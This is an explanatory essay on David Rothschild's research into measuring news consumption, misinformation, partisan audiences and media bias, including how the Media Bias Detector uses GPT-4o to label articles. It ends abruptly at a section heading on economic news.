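# David Rothschild's work on measuring the news and its effect on democracy

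## The 2021 proposal to measure the whole news system

David Rothschild is an economist at Microsoft Research in New York who studies public opinion and the market for news. According to his *CV*, he earned a doctorate in applied economics from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 2011 and ran PredictWise, a forecasting and polling project, from 2010 to 2020. His list of *Popular Writing* up to 2016 consists mostly of articles about polls and election forecasts, with an occasional Oscar prediction. He then turned to studying the news, working mainly with Duncan Watts, a sociologist who left Microsoft for the University of Pennsylvania in 2019, and Markus Mobius, an economist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

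The collaboration grew out of the 2016 US presidential election. Many academics and journalists feared that fake news (false or misleading material presented as legitimate news) had reached voters through social media and perhaps swung the result. Rothschild spent part of early 2017 at conferences where people discussed remedies such as news literacy classes or bans on certain actors. In a podcast interview, Microsoft Research's *Econ3* (2021), he recalled that he, Watts and Mobius began to suspect that everyone was looking for a solution without understanding the problem. Nobody seemed to know how much news people consumed, or what kind, so the three started Project Ratio to collect that data. In the December 2017 Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Don’t blame the election on fake news. Blame it on the media*, Watts and Rothschild argued that mainstream campaign coverage had shaped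 voters' views more than fake news had.

In *Measuring the news and its impact on democracy*, Watts, Rothschild and Mobius (2021) proposed that researchers build shared tools to study all the channels through which people get information, from television and radio to websites and social media. The paper sets out a full research agenda and contains no new data. It came out of a National Academy of Sciences colloquium in April 2019, and the academy's journal, PNAS, published it in April 2021.

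### Why look beyond fake news

The 2021 proposal begins with a count of paper titles on Google Scholar. More than 5,000 English-language academic publications since January 2017 had "fake news" in the title, compared with fewer than 100 in all the years before. Fewer than 600 since 2017 had "television news" or "TV news" in the title. This is a crude measure, since plenty of research on television uses neither phrase, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than eight to one. The gap is even odder given the team's earlier estimate that Americans get about five times as much news from television as online, and that fake news is under 1% of what they consume.

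Low consumption doesn't prove low influence, and the authors grant that rare exposure could still have large effects on some people. They nevertheless give three reasons to measure the whole news system.

Nobody knows how the effects of different kinds of news compare. A minute of fake news might persuade people more or less than a minute of real news. The authors cite findings that people of both parties trust mainstream outlets more than fake or highly partisan sites, and that audiences remember televised content better than online content. These results can be read in more than one way, since trust and recall are different from persuasion, and the recall studies date from 1997 to 2005, before most people read news on a phone.

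Mainstream outlets also spread falsehoods, often just by reporting them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq most news organisations repeated the US government's false claim to have unequivocal evidence that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction. In August 2009 the Republican politician Sarah Palin wrote that the proposed Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-insurance law, would create "death panels". More than 700 mainstream articles repeated the claim, even after fact-checkers had debunked it. (As the authors cite it, that figure doesn't separate articles that believed Palin from articles that quoted her in order to rebut her.)

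The last reason does the most to change the subject of study: a journalist can mislead people without writing anything false. Watts and colleagues list the ways:

- presenting partial or biased data
- quoting sources selectively
- omitting alternative explanations
- treating unequal arguments as equal
- confusing correlation with causation
- using loaded language
- insinuating a claim, for instance by quoting someone else who makes it
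- putting the facts in a strategic order
- changing the headline

An article can do any of these and still pass a fact-check. The authors use "misinformation, broadly construed" to cover both such coverage and outright falsehood.

*The data will save us* (Murrell, 2022), an article in Wharton's alumni magazine, describes an experiment by Watts and co-authors that gives some idea of how strong the effect can be. Participants bet on whether a university graduate or a dropout would found a billion-dollar company. Some first read true examples of successful graduates, some read about successful dropouts, and some read nothing. The researchers then said that they had picked the examples selectively and that many counterexamples existed. Even so, 87% of those who had read about graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who had read nothing and 32% of those who had read about dropouts.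 Betting on start-ups is very different from voting, and most people hold firmer views about politics than about founders, but the result does show that accurate, selected facts can change people's judgements even after a warning.

### What stands in the way

Watts and colleagues name three obstacles that had kept most researchers from taking this wider view. Researchers mostly work with small datasets that they build for a single study, so a finding about Twitter users in one year is hard to compare with a finding about television viewers in another. Much of the data is hard to get, because it is scattered across thousands of places and formats or belongs to companies that risk a lot and gain little by sharing it. Researchers also work in separate disciplines, including economics, political science, psychology and computer science, each with its own theories, methods and journals. Microsoft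 Research's *Project Ratio* (2019), the project's web page, listed much the same obstacles two years earlier.

### One story through four layers

The authors divide the information ecosystem into four layers, running from the publication of news to political action, and each layer needs its own data. A story from the 2016 campaign makes the division easier to follow. On 26 October the New York Times ran a front-page article, "Growing Costs of Health Law Pose a Late Test", about Donald Trump attacking Hillary Clinton over rising insurance premiums. In the CJR article, Watts and Rothschild objected that it failed to mention government subsidies, which meant that the increases would not change the price paid by 86% of people in the law's insurance marketplaces. (They coded front-page articles only from the text on the front page itself, so their method could miss details on the inside pages.)

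**Production** covers everything that publishers and broadcasters put out. Researchers would need a continuously updated catalogue of web, television and radio news. For the premiums story, the catalogue would show which outlets ran it, how prominently and for how long, and which mentioned the subsidies. Two editorial choices matter here. Selection is which topics and facts an outlet covers or leaves out, and framing is how it presents a story it does cover, through tone, emphasis, headline and choice of quotations.

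**Consumption and distribution** covers who saw the story. The main tool is the audience panel, a sample of people who agree to have their viewing or browsing recorded automatically. Companies such as Nielsen and Comscore already sell access to panels. A good one could show whether readers of the premiums article also saw a television report that explained the subsidies. But desktop panels don't record phone use, and only Facebook has data on what people read inside Facebook, so the authors want a dedicated mobile panel. They also want data on how stories spread through social media, email and messaging services.

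**Absorption and understanding** is what people notice, understand and believe after encountering the news. The proposal would measure it with regular polls and online experiments, drawing on Rothschild's earlier work with Andrew Gelman and others on getting usable estimates from unrepresentative samples. A pollster could ask whether respondents had heard about the premium increases, then whether they thought most marketplace customers would pay more. A poll reported by the Times in February 2017 had already found that almost 40% of Americans did not know that repealing the law would cause people to lose Medicaid coverage or insurance subsidies. But nobody could connect those answers to what the same people had read or watched, so the poll can't show whether news coverage was to blame.

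**Action and engagement** covers voting, donating, protesting and contacting legislators. The data would come from voter files, campaign contribution records, surveys and close observation of communities, with search queries and social-media likes as rough proxies for intent and interest. This is probably the hardest layer. Even if a perfect record showed that readers of the premiums story voted differently from other people, it would not establish whether the story changed their votes, because people who read the front page of the Times differ from non-readers in many other ways.

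### What the authors want to build

Their first objective is a shared data infrastructure covering all four layers. Large news archives already existed, including Media Cloud, GDELT and the Internet Archive's collection of television news, but they argue that such archives lack the range of sources, the openness about methods or the search tools that this research needs. Their main example is keyword search. A search for "Hillary Clinton emails" returns articles that contain the words but are about something else, and misses articles on the subject that use different words. The results also aren't labeled for partisanship or sentiment, so each research team cleans and labels the material itself, usually in a way that no other team can repeat.

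Watts and Rothschild had run into the problem in their own work. For the CJR article they collected every Times item containing "Clinton" or "Trump", which could also include items about Bill Clinton and Ivanka Trump. They then sorted the items with lists of word stems and checked the policy articles by hand. "Tax" was on the list of Trump scandal words, because of his unreleased tax returns, but not on the list of policy words, so they could have counted a short item about his tax plan as scandal coverage. The 2021 proposal is to process and label the raw material once, in the open, and let other researchers add better labels and methods.

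That leads to the second objective, called mass collaboration. Physicists share the Large Hadron Collider and biologists shared the Human Genome Project, but social scientists share little beyond a few long-running surveys. If many teams worked from the same news data, they could check each other's results and would not each have to pay to collect it. Rothschild and his coauthors admit that they can't guarantee other researchers will take up the idea.

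The third objective is to reach journalists, policymakers and the public through dashboards, which are web pages with interactive charts that update as data arrives. A published figure for the prevalence of fake news may be years old by the time people read it, but a dashboard could show the previous day's figure. Watts has since worked on both the data and the dashboards through the Computational Social Science Lab, which he launched at the University of Pennsylvania in March 2021.

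The fourth objective is partnership with industry. Technology companies hold data that no outsider can collect, and only they can let researchers test a change on a real platform, such as showing users more high-quality news. The best-known precedent was Social Science One, a commission of senior academics that arranged for researchers to receive approved company data. Participating companies gave up any right to suppress unwelcome results, though Facebook was the only participant at the time. Watts and colleagues propose starting with infrastructure that researchers design and run themselves, and they regard the two models as complementary.

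I think both halves of that judgement hold up. Rothschild and Watts used the Social Science One data, and Rothschild explained what it added in the Microsoft Research interview. Public figures on sharing, from a tool called CrowdTangle, suggested that hard-right publications dominated news on Facebook. The fuller data showed that most of the news people consumed there was mainstream. Without the company's help, outsiders would have had the wrong picture. But companies can withdraw their help. *Misinformed about misinformation* (Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, 2024) lists the rollback of CrowdTangle among several recent losses of access. Independent infrastructure protects researchers against some of these losses, but it can't show them what happens inside a closed platform.

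### Who decides what fair coverage would be?

The wider definition of misinformation is harder to apply. *The science of fake news* (Lazer, Baum and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper that Rothschild and Watts both co-wrote, took a narrower approach and classified fake news by publisher. Part of the appeal was that researchers didn't have to judge each story. Once misinformation includes slant and omission, they do, and to say that an article left out something important, they need a view of what it should have contained.

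The best-known figure in the CJR article is that the Times ran ten front-page stories on Clinton's emails in six days near the end of the 2016 campaign. It took 69 days to run as many that described either candidate's policies in any detail. The count is solid, since two researchers read every front-page article and hardly ever disagreed. Whether ten was too many depends on what campaign coverage is for. Watts and Rothschild assume it should above all inform voters about policy, which is reasonable but can't be proved with data. An editor could reply that the FBI had just reopened an investigation into a presidential candidate, and that this was news. Rothschild also ran a company that supplied Democratic campaigns before he went to graduate school, which gives sceptics a further reason to want the assumption stated openly.

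A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the usual definition of misinformation "hopelessly subjective" because different people find different things misleading. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that the field has no reliable method for determining what is true. Pasquetto and colleagues are more sympathetic to the research but still want researchers to explain why they count something as misleading, partly because the definition can determine the result. The problem looks small when researchers count only false claims from unreliable sites, but far larger when they count hyperpartisan coverage in mainstream outlets.

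Scientific claims can be judged by a firmer standard. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation as a stated or implied claim that conflicts with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. Some political coverage could be checked in a similar way. If the premiums story left readers believing that most marketplace customers would pay more, that belief was false, and anyone could verify this. But more evidence won't settle how many front pages the emails deserved.

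Watts and colleagues answer only part of this. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on what "the problem" is, and say they don't expect their approach to end the disagreement. They offer a way to argue about it using shared data, so that someone with another idea of fairness can apply different labels and see what changes. Researchers can also compare outlets with each other, which requires no standard of fairness. That seems close to Watts's own position. A donor quoted by Murrell remembers him saying that there is probably no absolute truth, but that researchers can detect bias. Comparison can show how Fox News differs from MSNBC, but it would have been much less useful in early 2003, when most outlets were repeating the same false claim about Iraq.

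## Audience data: how much news Americans consume, and where

In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) tried to add up everything Americans watched and read on televisions, computers and phones from January 2016 to December 2018. The 2021 proposal's claim about television's five-to-one lead over online news comes from this study. Allen and Howland analysed the data, and Watts drafted the paper. Rothschild and Mobius helped design the research, and Rothschild also worked on the figures.

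### How the 2020 study counted news

No single company records all three kinds of device, so the researchers combined several audience panels. For television, they used Nielsen's panel of about 100,000 people and counted time spent watching roughly 400 news programmes. This very wide category includes the evening news, breakfast shows, celebrity gossip on TMZ and late-night comedy such as The Daily Show.

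The data for computers and phones came from a Comscore panel. Online news meant time on more than 800 websites that mainly cover politics, business and world affairs, plus all time on the portals MSN, Yahoo and AOL. Fake news meant time on 98 sites that researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. That list is also broad, since it includes Breitbart, a right-wing site that publishes many true stories.

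Measuring news on social media required a different method, because people scrolling through Facebook see headlines they never click on, and the panels have no record of those headlines. The researchers turned to a second Nielsen panel, which covered only desktop computers and logged each page a person visited and the page that led there. They assumed that the links people click reflect what they see. If 5% of the clicks out of Facebook went to news sites (an invented number), then 5% of the time on Facebook would count as news. People rarely click from YouTube to other sites, so the researchers instead sampled 10,000 YouTube videos a month and used the share that YouTube filed under "news and politics".

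The estimate's main weakness is probably that it omits false claims with no link to click, such as those in a friend's post or a captioned picture.

### Forty seconds a day

The average adult spent 460 minutes a day on media, about 400 of them on content unrelated to news. Television news took up 54 minutes and online news 9.7. Fake news made up 0.15% of total media time, or about 41 seconds a day.

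Those 41 seconds are 0.15% of media time and about 1% of news time, but roughly 7% of online news time. The last figure isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's numbers and seems the fairest one to compare with claims about online fake news.

Older Americans consume much more news than younger ones. People aged 18 to 24 averaged 9 minutes of television news and 5 minutes of online news a day, while people aged 55 and over averaged 94 minutes of television news and 13 minutes of online news. The older group also saw more fake news, but no age group averaged more than a minute of it a day.

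Allen and colleagues also looked for a small group of heavy users that an average could hide. On desktop computers, 1.97% of panel members consumed more fake news than mainstream news. Most of them hardly read any news online, and the share fell to 0.7% when the researchers counted only those who averaged at least a minute of fake news a day. That share of American adults would be well over a million people.

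When Watts and colleagues summarised these results in 2021, they wrongly put fake news at less than a tenth of 1% of media consumption, which would be under 28 seconds a day. The error probably comes from the 2020 paper's closing discussion, which rounds 0.15% down to "about one-tenth of 1%". It hardly affects the argument.

The other, more important slip is the 2021 article's statement that almost half of Americans consume no online news whatsoever. The original figure was 44%, from about 15,000 people who belonged to both Nielsen panels, so it covers desktop computers only. Someone who read the New York Times only on a phone would have counted as reading no news online. Allen and colleagues explained this at the time. They still thought that most Americans spent less than a minute a day reading news online, but this assumed that phone reading is spread across the population much as desktop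 reading is. That assumption fails if many people read news only on their phones.

### Partisan audiences

Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, including Rothschild, Watts, Mobius and Howland, used Nielsen's television and desktop panels from 2016 to 2019 to study whether people hear from only one political side, which total minutes don't show. Their 2022 paper, *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, found that in an average month 17% of Americans were partisan-segregated through television and about 4% online.

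Both numbers depend on two choices. One is how much of a person's news time has to come from one side, and the authors tried 50% and 75%. The other is which sources count as partisan. They always placed Fox News on the right and MSNBC on the left, but they ran the numbers with CNN on the left and again with CNN in the centre. For websites, the wider definition covered anything more partisan than the Guardian on the left or FoxNews.com on the right, and the narrower one anything beyond Slate or Breitbart. Adding their left and right audiences together gives these shares of American adults:

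| Sources that count as partisan | Minimum share of news time | Television | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider definition (CNN on the left) | 50% | 17.1% | 4.2% |
| Wider definition (CNN on the left) | 75% | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| Narrower definition (CNN in the centre) | 50% | 12.0% | 1.8% |
| Narrower definition (CNN in the centre) | 75% | 8.6% | 1.0% |

The well-known 17% is the highest of four estimates. Television's lead over the internet is a more robust finding, because it grows from about four to one to almost nine to one as the definitions get stricter. The balance between left and right is much less robust, because it depends on how CNN is classified. If CNN is counted as left-wing, the left-wing and right-wing television audiences are nearly equal, at 8.7% and 8.4%. Counting it as centrist reduces the left-wing audience to 3.6% and leaves the right-wing one unchanged.

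Muise and colleagues' television figures leave out local news, which Allen and colleagues had found to be the most-watched kind of television news in every age group except the oldest. Someone who watched an hour of local news every evening and an hour of Fox News a week would count as having an entirely right-wing news diet. Adding local news wouldn't be simple, because some stations lean one way, but if most local news is fairly neutral, including it would lower the 17%, perhaps by a lot.

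On the loosest definition, more than a quarter of people with postgraduate degrees were partisan-segregated through television, compared with about 11% of people with no education beyond high school, which runs against the usual picture of who lives in an echo chamber.

Muise and colleagues also followed individuals from month to month. Among people who had just acquired a left-leaning online news diet, 20.6% still had it a month later and 1.9% after six months. For right-leaning online diets, the figures were 29.1% and 6.3%. Television diets lasted longer, with about 20% of left-leaning ones and 30% of right-leaning ones continuing for six months. Using an average of 25%, the researchers estimated that only about 4% of Americans were in a long-lasting echo chamber on television.

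That estimate may be too reassuring. A viewer whose share of partisan news falls from 51% to 49% counts as having left the echo chamber, even if the only change was one evening with another channel. The most partisan viewers also watch far more news than others. When viewers were grouped by similar habits, the most partisan groups made up 21% of the population but accounted for 64% of all the minutes of television news in the study. People in the Fox News group watched almost no other news channel, whereas even the most partisan online readers got some of their news from centrist sites.

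### Do different channels still show the same news?

Separate audiences would matter less if every channel carried roughly the same news. In *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Wolken, Rothschild and Watts examined whether this was the case. They used "shared reality" to mean that people get similar information about similar topics. The journal Scientific Reports published a revised version as *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* (2025).

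They collected transcripts of national news programmes that aired from December 2012 to October 2022 on the three big broadcast networks (ABC, CBS and NBC) and the three main cable channels (CNN, Fox News and MSNBC). They cut the transcripts into 13.4 million segments of up to 150 words and trained software to sort these into 24 topics, such as immigration, taxes and crime.

To measure selection, they compared two stations at a time and averaged the differences in the share of airtime the stations gave to each of the 24 topics. To measure framing, they calculated how often a listener could name the station after hearing a single word or two-word phrase from its coverage of a topic. A score of 0.50 means the listener can only guess.

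The broadcast networks were nearly interchangeable throughout the decade. Cable channels moved away from them, and Fox News also moved away from CNN and MSNBC, which grew more alike. In the framing measure, cable's distance from broadcast started at around 0.54 and rose by about 0.016. This small rise matters because slight clues add up over many phrases. In the earlier research on speeches in Congress that the measure comes from, an increase from 0.52 to 0.54 meant that a listener's confidence about the speaker's party after one minute of speech would go from 54% to 73%. Surprisingly, cable's hard news programmes contributed more to the growing gap with broadcast than its talk shows did.

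I trust the finding about topics less than the one about language. The 24 topics lean towards politics and cover 55% of the cable segments but only 28% of the broadcast ones, so the comparison leaves out most of what the broadcast networks showed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that the language score has a limitation too, because it can't separate framing from the choice of subtopic. If one channel covers crowded migrant camps and another covers crimes by migrants, they will use different words even if both report in a neutral tone. The researchers also call broadcast coverage neutral, but the scores only show that the three networks use similar language, which they could do while sharing a bias.

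The same project tracked who was watching, using a panel of about 115,000 people a month. In 2016, about 35% of adults got most of their television news from the broadcast networks. By 2023 about 25% did, while the share who relied mainly on cable stayed near 15%. Most people who gave up broadcast news don't seem to have switched to Fox or MSNBC, and many stopped watching television news altogether. In the 2023 version, Hosseinmardi and colleagues reported that the share of traditional television viewers who watched less than 30 minutes of news a month rose from 27% to 53% in seven years.

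Allen and colleagues wrote that essentially everyone saw a substantial amount of television news each day, but they based this on group averages. If more than a quarter of viewers were already watching under a minute a day in 2016, heavy viewers must have accounted for much of the 54-minute average.

### Does television still dominate?

Recent surveys show that more Americans get news online than from television. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,166 American adults in August 2026, 59% said they often got news from digital devices and 31% from television. According to the BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests*, a survey by the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that 54% of Americans got news from social media and video networks, 50% from television and 48% from news sites and apps. The Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) reports that television news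 use has kept falling since then, while online and social media use has risen slightly.

These figures count the people who use each news source, whereas the panel studies measure time spent, so the figures don't refute the panel studies. If a man watches an hour of evening news and then spends three minutes looking at headlines on his phone, a survey counts him once as a television user and once as an online user. A panel records 60 minutes of television news and three minutes of online news. The Reuters Institute warns readers not to treat its audience figures for news brands as time spent.

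People answering a survey also decide for themselves what news is. They may count a podcaster's monologue, which is on no researcher's list of 800 sites, and leave out an hour of TMZ. They also have to remember what they used, and two people with the same habits can answer differently, one choosing "often" and the other "sometimes".

The word "television" has become ambiguous. In the Pew Research Center's *When Americans say they get news from TV, what do they mean?*, based on an August 2025 survey, 57% of people who got news from television said it came mostly through cable, satellite or broadcast, and 34% said mostly through streaming. The panel in the shared-reality study doesn't cover households that have dropped cable and satellite for streaming, and the 2020 study counted a CNN clip on a phone as online news. TheWrap's *The Mainstream News Battle Hits YouTube* (2025) reported that the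 Fox News channel on YouTube had 2.3 billion views in roughly the first half of 2025, more than double the figure for the same period a year earlier. Some of the audience that television has lost may therefore still be watching the same presenters online.

Some of the disagreement must also reflect real change, since the 2020 study's data end in 2018. But television's lead was so large that even if television news time had halved since then, to 27 minutes a day, online news time would have had to almost triple to catch up. Television probably remains ahead in total minutes, mostly because of older viewers. Among people under 25, it led by only 9 minutes to 5, and I'd be surprised if it were still ahead.

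The pattern is similar internationally. In the Reuters Institute's *The different reasons why television, newspapers, and radio are losing their news* (2026), which covers 45 markets, 71% of people aged 35 and over who had ever watched television news weekly still did so, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 34. The institute attributes social media's rise to first place among news sources more to the decline of other sources than to its own growth.

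A better answer should come from the Computational Social Science Lab's news consumption dashboard. Reissman (2024) announced its launch that June. Its charts show how much time people spend on news and other media on televisions, computers, phones and tablets, and the lab planned to update them monthly with new Nielsen data. Users can look up partisan television audiences by state. In Pennsylvania, for example, 9.1% of people had a right-leaning television news diet and 10.4% a left-leaning one.

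The dashboard will still be poor at measuring news that doesn't come from news organisations. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Hosseinmardi, Rothschild, Watts and others found that online video was competing with cable and network news. But their detailed records came from desktop computers, and their phone data showed only the total time people spent in the YouTube app, not which videos they watched.

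A newer project by several of the same researchers, summarised in the Computational Social Science Lab's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), compares traditional news with "news-like" content across 1,690 YouTube channels. News-like content is material about current events from influencers and other people outside journalistic institutions. Traditional outlets produced more, but news-like content got significantly more views. The creators usually cited other people or other platforms, mostly X, as their sources. Views don't measure time spent watching, and a sample of channels can't show how much of the country's news comes this way. Still, a count that starts from a list of news publishers will miss much of this material, and the error will grow if audiences keep moving towards it.

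### What labels on whole sites miss

The 2020 study classified news by publisher, so it counted a true story on Breitbart as fake news and a false story in the New York Times as real news. Applied to early 2003, this method would have counted time spent on mainstream reports of Iraq's supposed weapons as ordinary news. The 0.15% could therefore be too high an estimate of outright falsehood on the listed sites, and it is certainly too low an estimate of falsehood across all sources.

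The partisan labels have a similar weakness. Muise and colleagues ranked websites by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them and labeled television by channel. But a conservative may pick out the few conservative articles on a liberal site, and a Fox News viewer may watch mainly its straight reporting. The researchers expect such errors to occur in both directions and not to change the main comparison, which is plausible given the large gap.

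Allen and colleagues did not check the accuracy or slant of any television programme, so the 54 minutes of television news Americans watch each day could contain a great deal of misinformation, in the broad sense that includes misleading coverage, or very little.

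## Data on news content: the Penn archive and the Media Bias Detector

For the 2017 CJR article, two researchers read all 399 articles that the New York Times ran on its front page from 1 September 2016 to election day. They judged that 150 were about the campaign. Of these, 80 covered the horse race (who was ahead, who was feuding with whom), 54 covered scandals and personal matters, and 16 covered policy. Of the scandal stories, 29 were about Trump and 25 were about Clinton. Six of the policy stories didn't describe what either candidate proposed, and only five compared the two candidates' plans.

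The Times website followed much the same pattern. Among 1,433 online articles that mentioned Trump or Clinton, Watts and Rothschild counted 291 about scandals or personal matters and 70 that mentioned policy. They concluded that the Times was typical of a mainstream press that had failed to tell voters what was at stake, and that improving real news mattered at least as much as stopping fake news. Their well-known comparison is that the Times ran as many front-page stories about Clinton's emails as about policy. There were ten email stories and ten policy stories that gave details, but Watts and Rothschild also made the claim about all policy issues, for which it is not true.

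A hand count like this is easy to check, but it is hard to extend from 399 articles, which two people can read, to the more than 140,000 involved in following ten publishers for a year.

### What PennMAP holds

The Penn Media Accountability Project (PennMAP) is the part of Watts's lab that gathers news and audience data. The Computational Social Science Lab's annual report lists three main collections. Nielsen supplies the audience data. TVEyes monitors about 2,500 television and radio stations around the world and supplies closed-caption transcripts. PeakMetrics supplies material from a continuously updated collection of news websites. According to the Penn Center on Media, Technology and Democracy's *Data Infrastructure* page, the content amounts to tens of terabytes, and the audience panels follow roughly 100,000 people over several years.

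Researchers can search years of television using captions, which record only words. A researcher can find every segment in which a presenter mentioned migrants, but can't tell from the captions what footage was on screen.

### How the Media Bias Detector works

The project's best-known tool, the Media Bias Detector, gathers articles directly from publishers' websites. It launched in June 2024 with ten publishers, including the New York Times, Fox News, Breitbart and the Guardian. The team added eleven more in May 2025, among them the BBC, Reuters and Newsmax. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, including Rothschild and Watts, describe the current method in *The Media Bias Detector* (2026).

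Five times a day, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Eastern time, software takes a snapshot of each publisher's homepage. It ranks the articles by prominence, using their distance from the top, the size of the headline and any pictures, and saves the text of the top 30. To limit costs, the team labels only the top 20. It ignores videos, podcasts and photo galleries.

A language model from OpenAI then assigns each article to exactly one of 33 topics, such as immigration, and one of 162 subtopics, even if the article is about several things. The topics belong to six broad categories. A topic that could fit more than one category goes under politics, which partly explains why politics makes up more than half of the 2024 articles.

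Next, the model GPT-4o writes a short analysis of the article's political lean and scores that lean from −5 (strong support for Democrats) to +5 (strong support for Republicans). It scores tone in the same way, from very negative to very positive, and classifies the article as a news report, an analysis or an opinion piece. It scores the headline's lean and tone separately.

The model also labels each sentence in the article as fact, opinion, borderline, quotation or other, and records its tone and which party it refers to, if any. A sentence is labeled as fact if evidence could prove or disprove it. The model doesn't check whether the sentence is true, so a false statement about Iraqi weapons would be labeled as fact.

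The software finds articles about the same event by turning each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then linking articles whose numbers are very similar. It treats any group of three or more linked articles as an event. A language model then adds articles that the first step missed and removes ones that don't belong. The software links the factual sentences within each event in the same way, to identify the facts that most publishers reported and the publishers that left them out.

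That last step is the closest the tool comes to measuring omission. If several publishers had explained in 2016 that subsidies protected most people from higher premiums, the tool could have flagged the ones that didn't. But if none had mentioned the subsidies, it would have had no basis for comparison.

### One article through the pipeline

Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also called *The Media Bias Detector*, published the labels for several sample articles. One is a Breitbart story from 1 August 2024 about a New York court that rejected Mayor Eric Adams's attempt to stop Texas from busing migrants to his city.

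The model classified the story under politics, then immigration, then government action. It labeled the story a news report because the text kept to court decisions and statements from the people involved. It gave the article a lean score of +4 because the article presented the ruling as a victory for Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and stressed his opposition to the Biden administration's border policies. The article's tone score was also +4. The headline scored +4 for lean and 0 for tone.

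The headline scores are odd. The model rated the headline's tone neutral on the grounds that it simply stated the outcome of a court case, but rated its lean strongly Republican because busing migrants is a Republican policy. A news agency's dry report of the same ruling might well have scored above zero too. The article's tone score has a similar problem. The model rated the article positive "towards Governor Greg Abbott", but the ruling was a defeat for Adams, so the score mostly repeats what the lean score already measures.

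A high lean score therefore doesn't show that a journalist slanted a story, because the event itself may have been good for one party. The scores are more useful when several publishers cover the same event, because then any difference has to come from the coverage.

### How well the labels match human judgement

For the 2026 paper, three people independently labeled each sample of articles, sentences or events, and Haider and colleagues compared their answers with the model's. The scores for lean and tone use Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. The other scores use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

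| Label | Sample | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article topic | 512 articles | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Article subtopic | 243 articles | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Political lean (r) | 50 articles | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Article tone (r) | 50 articles | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Report, analysis or opinion | 50 articles | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentence type, such as fact or opinion | 1,011 sentences | 0.57 | 0.60 |
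| Sentence tone | 1,011 sentences | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Party a sentence refers to | 1,011 sentences | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Event | one day's headlines | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model's labels agree with people's labels about as well as people's labels agree with each other. This comparison is a much better test than the one in the 2025 preprint, where annotators saw the model's label before giving their own and accepted 97% of its labels for sentence tone. That figure isn't directly comparable to kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, but I suspect that seeing the label first made a large difference. Annotators also check a random sample of the model's labels every day.

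I have two reservations about the scores for lean. The 50 articles came in equal numbers from every part of the scale, including the extremes, where it's easy to tell which side an article is on, so agreement is probably lower for ordinary news. A correlation also doesn't show constant error. If GPT-4o rated every article one point too far towards the Democrats, r would be the same. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the human raters, three doctoral students in communication, could be biased.

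The tool is mainly for comparing publishers, and a constant error would cancel out in those comparisons. Its ranking of the ten original publishers by average lean closely matches two earlier rankings that used other methods. A constant error would still matter for any claim that a publisher is neutral. It might also matter for the paper's finding that headlines lean slightly more Republican than their articles, since the validation didn't cover headlines.

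### Biden's age and Project 2025

With the 2024 data, the team repeated the 2017 count on a far larger scale. Haider and colleagues found more than four times as many articles about the presidential horse race as about all policy topics combined. On the Times front page in 2016, the ratio was five to one. The size of the 2024 gap depends a lot on definitions. The preprint covered the same ten publishers and the same year, but reported just over 8,000 horse-race articles and 3,000 on policy, a ratio of less than three to one. Between the two versions, the team revised its list of topics and the dataset shrank by roughly 10,000 articles.

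In December 2024, Rothschild, Tohidi and Watts published a more contentious comparison on the tool's blog, *Biden's age is 10.9x more important than Trump's Project 2025*. They were responding to Joseph Kahn, the executive editor of the Times, who had cited his newspaper's reporting on Project 2025 as evidence that it scrutinised Trump. Project 2025 was a plan for a second Trump term, led by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Of the 14,777 articles that appeared in the top 20 places on the Times homepage from 1 January to 5 November 2024, 293 were labelled as being about Biden's age and 27 as being about Project 2025, a ratio of 10.9 to one.

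The ratio was 48.7 at Fox News, 34.6 at Breitbart, 3.5 at the Guardian and 2.8 at HuffPost. The Washington Post covered Biden's age about as much as the Times did, but ran 45 articles on Project 2025.

The figure of 27 is probably too low because each article gets only one label. A story about Trump's immigration plans could discuss Project 2025 at length and still be labeled as immigration. The same rule could leave some articles about Biden's age out of the count, but age is more often the main subject of a story, while Project 2025, a 900-page policy plan, tends to come up in stories about particular policies.

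Whether a ratio of 10.9 shows bias depends on what it is compared with. In *Media Bias Detector*, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), including Rothschild and Watts, point out that bias in the statistical sense means a departure from a true value, and that news coverage usually has no known true value. Several other comparisons could be used instead.

Trump's age is the most natural comparison. He is only about three years younger than Biden, and a companion post, the Media Bias Detector's *A Comparison of Media Coverage on Trump’s Age vs Biden’s Age*, reported that Trump's age got too little attention after the September debate to register on the tool's events page. But events put Biden's age in the news in a way they didn't for Trump's. Haider (2024), in *Trump v Biden*, found that 102 of the 197 election stories in the two days after the June debate were mainly about Biden's age. Weeks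 of stories followed about whether he would withdraw, and in July he did. The December post gives only a total for the whole period, without the separate totals for the months before and after the June debate that would show how much of the gap came from these events.

Other publishers provide a second baseline. Compared with the Post, the Times seems to have given Project 2025 little coverage and Biden's age an ordinary amount. This is a fair finding about the Times, but it is much narrower than the headline suggests.

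A publisher's own stated aims could provide a third. The 2025 preprint argues that the horse-race figures cast doubt on news organisations' claims that they want to inform citizens about the most important issues. I find this approach the most persuasive because the standard comes from the publisher rather than the researchers. It works less well against Kahn, who said openly that he considered Biden's fitness an important subject.

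### Ten years of economic news

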